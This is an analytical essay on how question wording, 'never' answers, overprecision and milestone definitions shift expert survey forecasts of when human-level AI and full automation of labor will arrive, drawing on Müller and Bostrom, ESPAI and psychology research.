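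"Never" answers make the most difference at the 90 percent level, where Müller and Bostrom left out 28 of them (16.5 percent of respondents). If everyone else gave a year, the published median of 2075 falls between the 71st and 72nd of 142 dated answers. But a respondent who ticks "never" puts the 90 percent point later than any date offered, so those 28 answers should be ranked after all the dated ones.

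Ranking all 170 people puts the median between the 85th and 86th answers, 14 places later than ranking only those who gave a date. That is about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. Müller and Bostrom don't report the year at that rank, so the shift in years is unclear. The same correction moves the 50 percent median by only three or four places and the 10 percent median by one, so 2040 is much less affected than 2075.

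The 2011 poll gives a rough idea of how many years the median could shift if it included respondents who had no 90 percent year. Two respondents thought human-level machine intelligence impossible, and three more put its eventual probability between 50 and 90 percent, so five of the 35 had no year by which they considered it 90 percent likely. Counting those five as later than every dated answer would move the median from the middle of the 30 dated answers to the 18th earliest, which lies somewhere between the published median of 2150 and the upper quartile of 2250.

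Some people who would have ticked "never" may not have taken part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 other non-respondents by email and got three answers. These didn't suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are far too few to rule it out.

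### Ranges that miss too often

Psychologists measure overprecision with the hit rate, the share of people's ranges that contain the true value. For ranges from the 10 percent point to the 90 percent point, the hit rate should be 80 percent, but it is usually lower.

In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for percentile points on ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965. Block and Harper report that only about a third of the true values fell between the 25 and 75 percent points, when half should have. Alpert and Raiffa then described typical overconfidence to some participants at length and implored them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning their outer percentile points. The share of true values between the 25 and 75 percent points rose to 43 percent. Moore and Healy report in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that 90 percent ranges typically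 contain the right answer less than half the time.

Asking for a higher confidence level doesn't necessarily produce ranges that contain the true value more often. Some of Block and Harper's participants gave 50 percent ranges for unfamiliar quantities, and others gave 90 percent ranges. Without any other prompting, both kinds of range contained the true value about 35 percent of the time.

In a 1974 article, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described people who gave 10 and 90 percent points, the same outer points used in the AI surveys, for quantities such as the Dow Jones average on a future date. Block and Harper calculate that 52 percent of the true values fell within these 80 percent ranges and about 24 percent fell beyond each end. If AI researchers were equally overprecise, Müller and Bostrom's years of 2022 and 2075 would be closer to 25 and 75 percent points. The group median could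 stay at 2040, because each person's range can widen without changing her 50 percent year. An aggregate forecast might still change, since it depends on each person's whole curve.

### Other ways to ask for a range

In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared asking people directly for an 80 percent range with asking for each end separately: a number that the truth had a 90 percent chance of being above, and another that it had a 90 percent chance of being below. Both versions ask for the same range, but *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reports that the separate questions modestly reduced overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites a comparison of this kind in which 39 percent of single ranges contained the truth, against 57 percent of ranges built from separate points.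 The AI surveys already ask for separate points, so they probably avoid the worst of the overprecision.

People also tend to be less overprecise when they judge a range than when they produce one. Haran and colleagues describe research in which some participants produced 90 percent ranges and others judged those ranges less than 90 percent likely to contain the truth.

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) explains the difference with a "naïve sampling model", in which people accurately describe the cases they know about but assume that this small sample looks just like the wider population. For example, someone might remember four comparable cases and treat the lowest and highest as the ends of a nearly certain range. The four values divide the scale into five parts, and a new case from the same population is equally likely to fall in any of them. Only three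 of the five parts lie inside the range, so the range has a 60 percent chance of containing the new case.

If someone gives her a fixed range and asks how likely the new case is to fall inside it, she can answer with the share of her four cases that do. Over many such samples, that share is right on average. It is less clear how the model applies to AI timelines, because HLMI has no past cases to remember. A forecaster would have to draw on something else, such as the history of other technologies.

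In 2010, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published a four-step question in which experts both produce a range and judge it. An expert gives a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, without being told what confidence level the range should have, and then says how confident she is in it. For HLMI, she might give limits of 2032 and 2070, a best guess of 2040 and a confidence of 60 percent. An analyst who needs an 80 percent range could move each limit a third farther from the best guess, which gives about 2029 to 2080.

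*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the main result from Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. The experts' 80 percent ranges contained the true value 68.1 percent of the time, so the experts were overconfident by 11.9 points (95 percent interval 3.5 to 20.3). The researchers call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies may have used easier or harder questions.

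Haran and colleagues went further by asking people to assign a probability to every bin, much as in the chips method. In their first experiment, 103 people used three formats to forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Single 90 percent ranges and ranges between separate 5 and 95 percent points both had a hit rate of 74 percent, so splitting the question brought no gain here. The ranges implied by the bins had a hit rate of 88 percent. They were also wider than the single ranges, averaging 32°F against 24°F, but their midpoints were not significantly closer to the actual temperature. In a second experiment, each of 116 people used only one format, and the hit rate was 29 percent for single ranges and 74 percent for bins.

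A better hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less confident. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, point out that people filling in bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, including some they think impossible, which would widen the implied range without changing their beliefs. They ran ten preregistered studies in which people made predictions, such as how many points a football team would score, and some also filled in bins. All participants then rated their confidence in the same way.

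Hu and Simmons expected the bins to lower confidence, but the bins usually raised it. In one study, the width of a person's 90 percent range was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet on their prediction (a correlation of −0.05), while their confidence rating was modestly related to it (0.28). If the same is true of AI researchers, the gap between someone's 10 and 90 percent years is a poor measure of how firmly they hold their view.

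Bins may also leave people's ranges too narrow. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) covers quantities that vary from case to case, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. The distributions people gave were roughly as wide as the real ones. But they needed to be wider to be well calibrated, because people who don't know the real distribution may put its center in the wrong place. Participants knew their knowledge was limited but still didn't widen their answers enough. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by allowing for delays along the route she expects progress to take, but not for the chance that she is wrong about the route.

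### Whether the middle or the ends come first

The SRI interviewers avoided starting with the median because it can act as an anchor and make ranges too narrow. Block and Harper tested a similar idea and found the opposite. In two experiments on unfamiliar quantities, students' 50 percent ranges contained the true value about 35 percent of the time when they went straight to the range, and 46 or 47 percent of the time when they wrote down a best estimate first. In another experiment, with 90 percent ranges, writing an estimate first raised the share from 35 to 44 percent.

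Thinking of an estimate made no difference unless people wrote it down. Those who wrote it down also rated their ability to estimate the quantity lower, at 3.5 out of 10 against 4.3, so seeing a guess on paper may remind people how little they know. The centers of their ranges were not significantly more accurate. These findings don't directly contradict the older ones, because a best estimate need not be a median and the older experiments asked for quartiles. In one of their studies, Hu and Simmons had people fill in bins either before or after giving their best guess, and the order did not change the conclusion about confidence.

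The forms used in 2011 and by Müller and Bostrom had the boxes for 10, 50 and 90 percent side by side in that order. Respondents who worked from left to right therefore gave their earliest date first, which might have pulled their 50 percent year earlier. Neither survey varied the order, and respondents could start with any box. None of the three AI surveys had a comparison group that gave only a 50 percent year, so it is unknown whether asking for the other points moved the medians.

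### From trivia questions to technology dates

No participants in these experiments forecast long-range technology dates. Alpert and Raiffa, like Block and Harper, mostly asked about facts participants could have looked up. Haran and colleagues asked about the weather a month ahead, and Hu and Simmons asked about upcoming games and other people's preferences. The finding that people's ranges are too narrow has held up across many kinds of questions, so it would be surprising if AI researchers were an exception, though it is much harder to say how overprecise they are.

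One reason to expect experts' ranges to be much too narrow is that the arrival of HLMI is unfamiliar to everyone, even AI researchers who know their field well. In one of Block and Harper's experiments, students who had received no warning gave 50 percent ranges for various quantities. Their ranges contained the true value 49 percent of the time for familiar things, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, but only 29 percent of the time for unfamiliar ones.

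Psychologists can measure a hit rate because each participant answers many questions with different true values. Müller and Bostrom's respondents all gave dates for the same milestone. Once it arrives, every range will be checked against the same date, so one surprise could make most of them wrong. That would not show how often these people's ranges miss in general. To measure that, an organizer would need their forecasts for many separate milestones, most of them near enough to check.

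## Asking for a year versus asking for a probability

AGI-09, the 2011 Oxford poll and Müller and Bostrom's survey all supplied probabilities and asked for years, so they can't show whether supplying years would have led to different dates. ESPAI can, because it randomly gave half the respondents fixed-probabilities questions and the other half fixed-years questions.

When the 2023 survey supplied the years for HLMI, it used 10, 20 and 40 years ahead instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50. AI Impacts gave each person the same form of question throughout the survey to reduce confusion.

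Because the assignment was random, any difference between the halves comes from the form of the question or from chance. With roughly 850 HLMI forecasts in each half, chance can't explain much of the difference. Nobody saw both forms, so the results can't show how many researchers would have contradicted themselves, or which answer they would have kept after noticing.

### The effect in each edition

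Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the form of the question affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey, and in their pilot studies too. For HLMI, they also ran a regression that predicts the logarithm of a respondent's median number of years from gender, citations, seniority, region of undergraduate study and the form of the question. The coefficient for fixed probabilities is −0.34. Since e^−0.34 is about 0.71, respondents given fixed probabilities put HLMI about 29 percent closer than otherwise similar respondents given fixed years.

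For a man of average seniority and citations who studied in Asia, the equation gives about 38 years with fixed years and 27 with fixed probabilities. The estimate is imprecise, though. Its standard error of 0.17 is compatible with fixed probabilities making the forecast anywhere from 1 to 49 percent closer, and the p-value of 0.044 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Region mattered far more in the same regression, with study in North America instead of Asia nearly tripling the number of years.

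In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues again found that asking about fixed years produced systematically later dates than asking about fixed probabilities. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50 percent after 17 years among people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years among people given fixed years. The published date of 2047, 24 years ahead, pools the two groups. A doubling is slightly more than the 2016 regression allows, but that regression compares individual medians while the 2023 figures come from averaged curves, so it would be rash to conclude that the effect has grown.

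The 17-year gap is larger than the change in opinion that made the 2023 survey newsworthy. The pooled forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. The question form doesn't explain this shift, because both surveys used both forms. Even the fixed-years respondents in 2023 gave an earlier date than all respondents combined in 2022 (34 years ahead versus 37). Grace and colleagues also compared the fixed-probabilities respondents from the two years and found a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0001).

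AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the survey's fourth edition, from 2024. Its full title describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from year to year, and has kept all the alternative framings because the early editions showed that answers were sensitive to them. The 2023 edition is still the largest of the four.

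### What the two halves answered in 2023

An aggregate forecast depends on the curve that analysts fit to each person's answers, so it helps to look at what people typed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers for both forms. The group medians were:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance | Fixed years: chance within the stated time |
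|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

These medians can be compared without fitting curves. If half of a group says a 50 percent chance will be reached within 20 years, then half the group puts the chance by year 20 at 50 percent or more, so the group's median answer to a question about year 20 should be 50 percent. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median time to a 50 percent chance was 20 years. The other half was asked for the chance by year 20, and their median answer was 30 percent.

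The fixed-years half reached a median of 50 percent only at 40 years. The raw medians therefore double from 20 to 40 years, just as the aggregate forecasts double from 17 to 34. The fixed-years half's average answers rise from 34.7 percent at 20 years to 54.6 percent at 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50 percent after about 35 years, so the published figure of 34 depends little on the choice of curve.

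FAOL is different because the fixed-years half gave a median chance of only 10 percent at 50 years, the last year on the form. To estimate a 50 percent year, an analyst has to extend the curve well beyond their answers. If the median kept rising at the rate it showed between 20 and 50 years, it would reach 50 percent after 200 years. If it instead climbed from 10 to 50 percent in 30 years, as the other half's medians did, it would get there after 80. Both extensions are reasonable, and an analyst can't tell from the answers which is closer to the respondents' beliefs.

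The fixed-probabilities form has the opposite weakness, since its lowest probability is 10 percent. When the fixed-years form asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years, at least half the respondents wrote 0 percent, and the average was 6 percent. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities form had a median of 40 years for a 10 percent chance, which shows only that the typical chance within a decade is below 10 percent.

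Question wording also affected forecasts for a less far-reaching milestone than the two above. Respondents who got the FAOL questions also forecast when machines could fully take over four specific occupations, including retail salesperson. Adamczewski shows that about 85 percent of respondents given fixed probabilities thought there was at least an even chance of this happening for retail salespeople by 2043. Among those given fixed years, the median chance for 2043 was 50 percent, so only about half thought so.

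The gap is at least as striking for later dates. More than 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities half named a year before 2073 for their 90 percent point, but the fixed-years half's median chance for 2073 was 90 percent, so only about half of that group gave a chance that high. Depending on the question, a survey writer could report that a large majority of the same population, or only about half, expect machines to be able to do this job by a given date.

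### Where on the curve the forms disagree

One can compare the forms at each of the supplied years by drawing straight lines between the medians of the fixed-probabilities half. For example, that half's medians for HLMI were 5 years for a 10 percent chance and 20 years for a 50 percent chance, so a straight line between them gives a chance of about 23 percent at 10 years.

| Milestone and horizon | Fixed probabilities, by interpolation | Fixed years, as answered | Gap |
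|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 23% | 10% | 13 points |
| HLMI, 20 years | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| HLMI, 40 years | 77% | 50% | 27 points |
| FAOL, 50 years | 23% | 10% | 13 points |

Only the 20-year row avoids interpolation, so the other gaps are rough. For HLMI, the disagreement grows with the horizon and is largest at 40 years. The gap in years also grows. The two halves' forecasts reach 10 percent after 5 and 10 years (a gap of 5 years), 30 percent after about 12.5 and 20 (about 7.5), and 50 percent after 20 and 40 (20).

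The ratios are much steadier, between 1.6 and 2, as though the fixed-years half had drawn a similar curve on a stretched time axis. The medians are not enough to tell whether the stretch continues above 50 percent, because the fixed-years half's median never goes higher.

Adamczewski also gives the 15th and 85th percentile answers, and the reasoning about medians applies to them too. The most hopeful 15 percent of respondents put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at most 7 years away with fixed probabilities and at most 10 years away with fixed years. The most doubtful 15 percent put a 10 percent chance at least 20 years away with fixed probabilities, and saw at most a 10 percent chance within 40 years with fixed years. The effect therefore doesn't come from a few enthusiasts or skeptics, though it looks smaller among the hopeful.

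For FAOL, the pattern is clearer among the most hopeful respondents, whose answers to the two forms differ only at higher probabilities. In both forms, the most hopeful 15 percent see at least a 10 percent chance within 10 years. Within 20 years, they see at least a 50 percent chance with fixed probabilities and at least a 30 percent chance with fixed years. With fixed probabilities, this minimum reaches 90 percent by year 35, while with fixed years it is only 60 percent at year 50.

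### Why supplied years might give later dates

Respondents might treat the years on the form as hints about when the milestone is likely to arrive, and so put much of their probability near those years even if they would otherwise have answered differently. For retail salespeople, most respondents given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance within 20 years, so a form with years up to 50 could pull the forecast later. For FAOL, the median among respondents given fixed probabilities was 70 years, beyond every year on the form, so the same effect should make the forecast earlier, but it moved later.

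Anchoring on particular years could still have some effect. A survey could test this by giving random groups different sets of years, such as 5, 10 and 20 for one group and 20, 50 and 100 for another, and comparing their answers for year 20. A difference would mean that the other years had influenced the answers. ESPAI used 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, but this variation can't test for anchoring because the milestones also differ.

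Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias, partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). People's probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up, because they start by giving each option an equal share and don't adjust far enough. The HLMI question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years from now, which divides the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. Equal shares would give each period 25 percent, making the cumulative chances 25, 50 and 75 percent at the three dates.

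Equal shares would give chances of 25, 50 and 75 percent, almost the same as the fixed-probabilities half's 23, 50 and 77 percent. If partition dependence were the main cause, supplying years should therefore have left the HLMI forecasts about the same, but the medians were 10, 30 and 50 percent. FAOL fits even worse, since equal shares would have raised the chances towards those levels, and respondents gave 0, 2 and 10 percent. ESPAI asks for cumulative chances and never shows the four periods as options, so perhaps few respondents thought in terms of those periods.

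A general pull towards 50 percent also explains only some of the results. People who are unsure often say "fifty-fifty", which would lower a chance of 77 percent and raise one of 23 percent. The HLMI answers for 40 years and the retail answers fit this pattern. But the HLMI chance at 10 years and the FAOL chance at 50 years both fell from about 23 percent to 10, away from 50.

Reluctance to state high probabilities is a better explanation. Writing "90 percent" for something that has never happened might feel risky. The fixed-probabilities form avoids this because the 90 percent is already in the question and respondents only have to give a year. This would explain why the gap for HLMI is widest at 40 years, and why the most hopeful FAOL respondents agree at 10 percent but diverge at higher percentages.

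Reluctance to state high probabilities can't be the whole explanation, however. More than a quarter of the fixed-years half wrote 100 percent for retail salespeople in 2073, so plenty of researchers will state a high probability when they think a milestone is easy. Reluctance also can't explain the low end of the HLMI curve. A researcher who believes there is a 23 percent chance within ten years can write 23 without sounding reckless, yet the median was 10.

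The fixed-probabilities question might also push dates earlier. Asking when a milestone will be 90 percent likely implies that it eventually will be. Respondents who doubt this can write a huge number, and a few evidently did, since the mean answer for a 90 percent chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Other doubters may have accepted the premise and written something like 100. When the question fixes the years instead, doubters can give low probabilities.

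Müller and Bostrom's survey included "never" boxes, and only about 4 percent of respondents ticked "never" for a 50 percent chance. If a similar share of ESPAI respondents thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent but named a date anyway, correcting their answers would move the median by about two percentile ranks. That shift is far too small to turn 20 years into 40, although the effect on the 90 percent year could be larger.

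Another possibility that fits the direction of the difference for all three milestones is that people lean towards small numbers in both forms. They may start from zero, or from a small first answer, and not move far enough up. Answers that are too small would make the milestone early in the fixed-probabilities form, where they are years, and late in the fixed-years form, where they are probabilities. Neither half would then be giving its real view, and what researchers believe would lie somewhere between the two.

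This is a conjecture, and the most hopeful FAOL respondents, who show no gap at 10 years, are weak evidence against it. A survey could easily test it by asking some respondents for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived within 20 years. A tendency to give small numbers would then make HLMI look earlier, while a reluctance to predict HLMI would still make it look later. A survey could also reverse the order of the questions, since someone who starts with the 90 percent year has a large number in mind when she reaches the 50 percent year.

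It may also be that experts don't have much of a view to recover. Adamczewski remarks that, with effects this large, purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. Someone who has never thought about the chance of HLMI by 2043 has to make up an answer on the spot, and may well give an inconsistent one when asked for a year instead. Adamczewski still thinks a combined result is useful, and points out that Grace and colleagues combine the two question forms in their headline figures while keeping HLMI and FAOL separate.

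### Experiments on other subjects

Psychologists knew before ESPAI that the two forms give different distributions. Grace and colleagues cite two earlier pieces of forecasting research that documented this, both involving the psychologist Thomas Wallsten. They say psychologists studying forecasts tend to fix the value and ask for a probability, while surveys about HLMI had fixed the probability and asked for a year. They found no clear guidance in this literature on which form is more accurate, and averaged the two.

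Most of the older research concerns the width of people's distributions and offers little evidence on whether they are early or late. In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions on Continuous Variables* (1978), David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards found that people who supplied values for stated probabilities were badly overprecise, while people who supplied probabilities for stated values were much less so. The wheel experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* also found a slight advantage for fixing the value.

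If AI researchers responded like the 1978 participants, giving them years and asking for probabilities should spread their curves out, moving the early part earlier and the late part later while leaving the middle in place. In ESPAI's HLMI answers, only the late part moved as expected. The typical 10 percent point moved later, from 5 years to 10, and the middle also moved later. The AI results therefore combine at most some widening with a shift towards later dates that the older experiments give no reason to expect.

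Research on time estimates is closer in subject, and it found the opposite. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-Based Effort Estimation* (2010), Magne Jørgensen and Torleif Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how many hours a piece of work would take, and others how much of it they could complete in a stated number of hours. The second group's answers implied that the same work needed much less effort. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's follow-up experiments suggested that the stated time acts as an anchor.

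The stated hours resemble ESPAI's fixed years, since both fix the time and ask what will have happened by then. But fixing the time made software professionals more optimistic and AI researchers less optimistic. That could be partly because the professionals were estimating their own work, and they answered with an amount of work, which has no natural upper limit, instead of a probability, which can't exceed 100 percent.

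However, the software result fits poorly with the conjecture about small numbers. If people lean towards small answers of every kind, those given a fixed number of hours should have named a small amount of work and so appeared pessimistic. The conjecture may hold for probabilities but not for workloads, in which case something other than the size of the number also affects people's answers.

### Comparing surveys that use different forms

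The effect complicates tracking expert opinion over time. When Müller and Bostrom asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of the milestone, the median answer was 28 years ahead. ESPAI's pooled forecast in 2016 was 45 years ahead, partly because ESPAI set a harder milestone and partly because half its respondents got a question form that Müller and Bostrom never used and that leads to later dates. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become much more cautious.

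A fairer comparison would use the group median of only the ESPAI respondents who were given fixed probabilities, since Müller and Bostrom published the same statistic. For 2023 that median is 20 years, compared with 24 for the pooled aggregate. By this measure the expected wait fell by eight years in the decade or so between the surveys, rather than four, even though the milestone in the later survey was harder.

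The same caution applies to LEAP's dates for AGI, which also came from a fixed-probabilities question. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities half is the natural comparison. Comparing LEAP's dates with ESPAI's 2047 would mix the effect of the question's form with differences in panel, definition and survey year.

Changes between ESPAI editions are safer to interpret, provided each edition gives the two forms equal weight. But the raw fixed-years answers are still not directly comparable. "Within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey, so a respondent whose beliefs about the calendar date had not changed would give a slightly higher probability in 2023. Adamczewski gives this as one reason for fitting a curve to each person's answers, which lets analysts read off the probability for any calendar year.

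## How the description of the milestone moves the median

In the 2023 ESPAI, giving respondents years and asking for probabilities, instead of the reverse, doubled the expected wait for HLMI. Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) had a larger effect. The aggregate forecast reached 50 percent after 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs about AI.

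HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, but Grace and colleagues set the same standard for both: unaided machines must do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, they also tell respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

### Why "every task" seems to include every occupation

A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, performs the operation, handles complications and talks to the family. She also has to decide what to do next and notice when a plan is failing. These are all tasks, and HLMI covers every task. If machines can do each of them better and more cheaply than she can, they can do her job better and more cheaply too.

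Read literally, then, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could even arrive slightly earlier, because the FAOL question asks only whether machines "could be built" for each occupation, while the HLMI question asks what machines can do. The forecasts went the other way in all three editions:

| Edition | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
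| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 FAOL date as 2138, which matches the 122 years in their original paper.)

The size of the gap at 50 percent depends partly on how analysts extend the FAOL curves, but there is a gap however they extend them. The years by which the forecasts reach 10 percent are 10 to 21 years apart. The raw fixed-years answers from 2023 also show the gap without any curves, with a median chance of arrival within 20 years of 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL.

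Between 2016 and 2022, the 50 percent year moved one year earlier for HLMI and 28 years later for FAOL. The choice of milestone also affects whether researchers appear to have hardly changed their minds or to have become much more doubtful. Some of the FAOL movement may be due to chance, since only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

### Disruption, question order, physical work and adoption

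The questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". The other differences remained because the wording barely changed between editions, and Grace and colleagues report no experiment that separates their effects. The survey's results still give some idea of how much each difference could explain.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. Researchers could test this by adding the assumption to the FAOL question for a random half of respondents.

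Even without that test, the raw answers suggest that disruption can't explain much of the gap. Suppose respondents see HLMI and FAOL as the same event and give it a 30 percent chance within 20 years if nothing disrupts science. Their overall chance must then be at least 30 percent multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For the overall chance to be only 2 percent, the chance of no disruption could be at most 0.02 / 0.30, or about 7 percent, so respondents would have to think a major disruption to science within 20 years was at least 93 percent likely. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people, but most researchers are unlikely to put the chance of disruption anywhere near that high.

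Question order is another possible cause. Before answering about FAOL, respondents forecast when machines could take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast when that would happen. Thinking about hard cases could lead them to give a later date for FAOL. Researchers could test this by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions, or by asking some respondents, before the HLMI question, to name the task they expect to become automatable last and forecast when it will.

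Results from 2016 suggest that order isn't the whole explanation, because a single occupation was enough to produce much later dates than HLMI. Grace and colleagues break these forecasts down by where respondents studied as undergraduates:

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| Full automation of labor | 104 | 169 |

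Respondents estimated when AI research would be automated before they reached the FAOL question. Even so, the Asian group put the automation of AI research 79 years after HLMI and five years after the automation of all occupations, which include AI research. The five-year inconsistency may be noise, since perhaps thirty people in the group answered these questions. But the 2023 forecasts also put the automation of surgeons' and AI researchers' work later than HLMI.

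In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possibilities from their experience testing the questions. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also assume that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, although the question says otherwise.

A survey could test the physical-work explanation by telling a random half of HLMI respondents that physical tasks count, or by limiting FAOL to desk jobs. The existing answers don't support it. AI research involves little manual labor, yet its date was later than HLMI's. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences, with 77. Respondents who were asked about wiring a new house, which is clearly physical work, put it 17 years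 away, earlier than HLMI.

The popularity of computing jobs could have another cause. The respondents are AI researchers, and people may see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's. Asking surgeons or electricians the same questions would show whether each profession expects to be among the last to be automated.

A survey could test for confusion about adoption by asking both when machines could do a job and when most employers will have switched to them. If respondents to the original FAOL question confused the two, asking for both should produce an earlier feasibility date. Adoption can't have added decades to the forecast for every occupation, though, because in 2016 the forecasts for truck drivers ranged from 10 to 13 years across the three main regions, and those for retail salespeople from 10 to 20. Slow adoption seems a better explanation for long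 forecasts in surgery, where regulators and patients would have a say, than in AI research, where employers would have strong reasons to use the machines quickly.

### One event or two

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues call FAOL "logically similar" to HLMI, and the argument from the surgeon's tasks supports this claim. On this view, researchers have no settled date in mind, and the words "task" and "occupation" make them think of different examples. "Every task" may suggest typical tasks, most of which seem within reach, while the FAOL questions make people look for the hardest job.

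One of the survey's own results fits this explanation. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years later than their date for HLMI, which covers *every* task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because human mathematicians seldom solve such problems, and machines could outperform them before solving one. The difference is also small, and the mathematics date is based on about 250 forecasts, compared with 1,714 for HLMI. Still, it suggests that people answering about HLMI weren't thinking much about the hardest tasks.

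The two milestones may be separate events, because respondents may read "task" more narrowly than the definition intends. The same survey asks about 39 specific tasks, including folding laundry and transcribing speech. A researcher with these in mind may think of a task as short and well specified. A job goes on for years, and much of the work is finding out what needs doing. She could expect machines to do every short task by 2047 and every job by 2116 without contradicting herself. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

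A survey could help settle this by showing the same people both definitions and their answers to each. If most of them changed one date to match the other, that would point to a framing effect. If most kept both dates and could explain the difference, that would mean the questions are about different milestones. Merging the two sets of answers into one forecast makes much more sense if the gap is a framing effect.

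The 2016 dates for AI researchers make it likely that the word "occupation" explains much of the difference in forecasts, since respondents gave those dates before seeing either the word "every" or the FAOL question. It is still unclear whether respondents made a mistake or read the question reasonably. Either way, the 2047 forecast doesn't show that researchers in 2023 thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do everyone's job by then.

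### Why survey medians don't form a time series

Other surveys set quite different milestones. The table gives the headline 50 percent years, or the median best guess for AGI-09:

| Survey | Milestone | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 Oxford poll | Matching humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Doing most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
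| ESPAI 2016 | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| ESPAI 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| LEAP 2026 | Outperforming 90th-percentile professionals on 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Part of the 21-year rise in the median between Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI 2016 probably comes from a harder definition of the milestone. The ESPAI team started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and deliberately made it more demanding. They changed "most" to "every", raised the standard from a typical human to better than human workers, and required machines to be cheaper. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues note that surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates.

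Changing "most" to "every" can have a very large effect on its own. Suppose an expert thinks machines will master ten occupations in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2045, 2055, 2075 and 2110. Her forecast would be 2040 for "most" and 2110 for "every", and the 70-year difference comes entirely from the definition. "Every" also makes the answer depend on the hardest occupation alone. Without it, the date would fall from 2110 to 2075.

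The Turing test is a different kind of milestone, because a machine could pass it and still be unable to do a surgeon's job or do anything cheaply. We may therefore learn little about the accuracy of a forecast for HLMI from whether a forecast for the test comes true.

The assumptions given to experts also vary. The 2011 poll, Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI's HLMI question all tell experts to assume no major disruptions. This removes some causes of delay, but an expert can still think the milestone will never arrive. LEAP's date question assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so an expert who thinks AGI is unlikely this century can still give an early date. In ESPAI, the same doubts would make her 50 percent year later.

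Surveys that use the same definition come closest to a fair comparison. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts a question almost identical to ESPAI's HLMI question. According to the 2016 ESPAI paper, the median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 for his AI experts, 2065 for his roboticists and 2057 for ESPAI's machine learning researchers. These medians span eight years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks within ESPAI made a difference of about 75 years.

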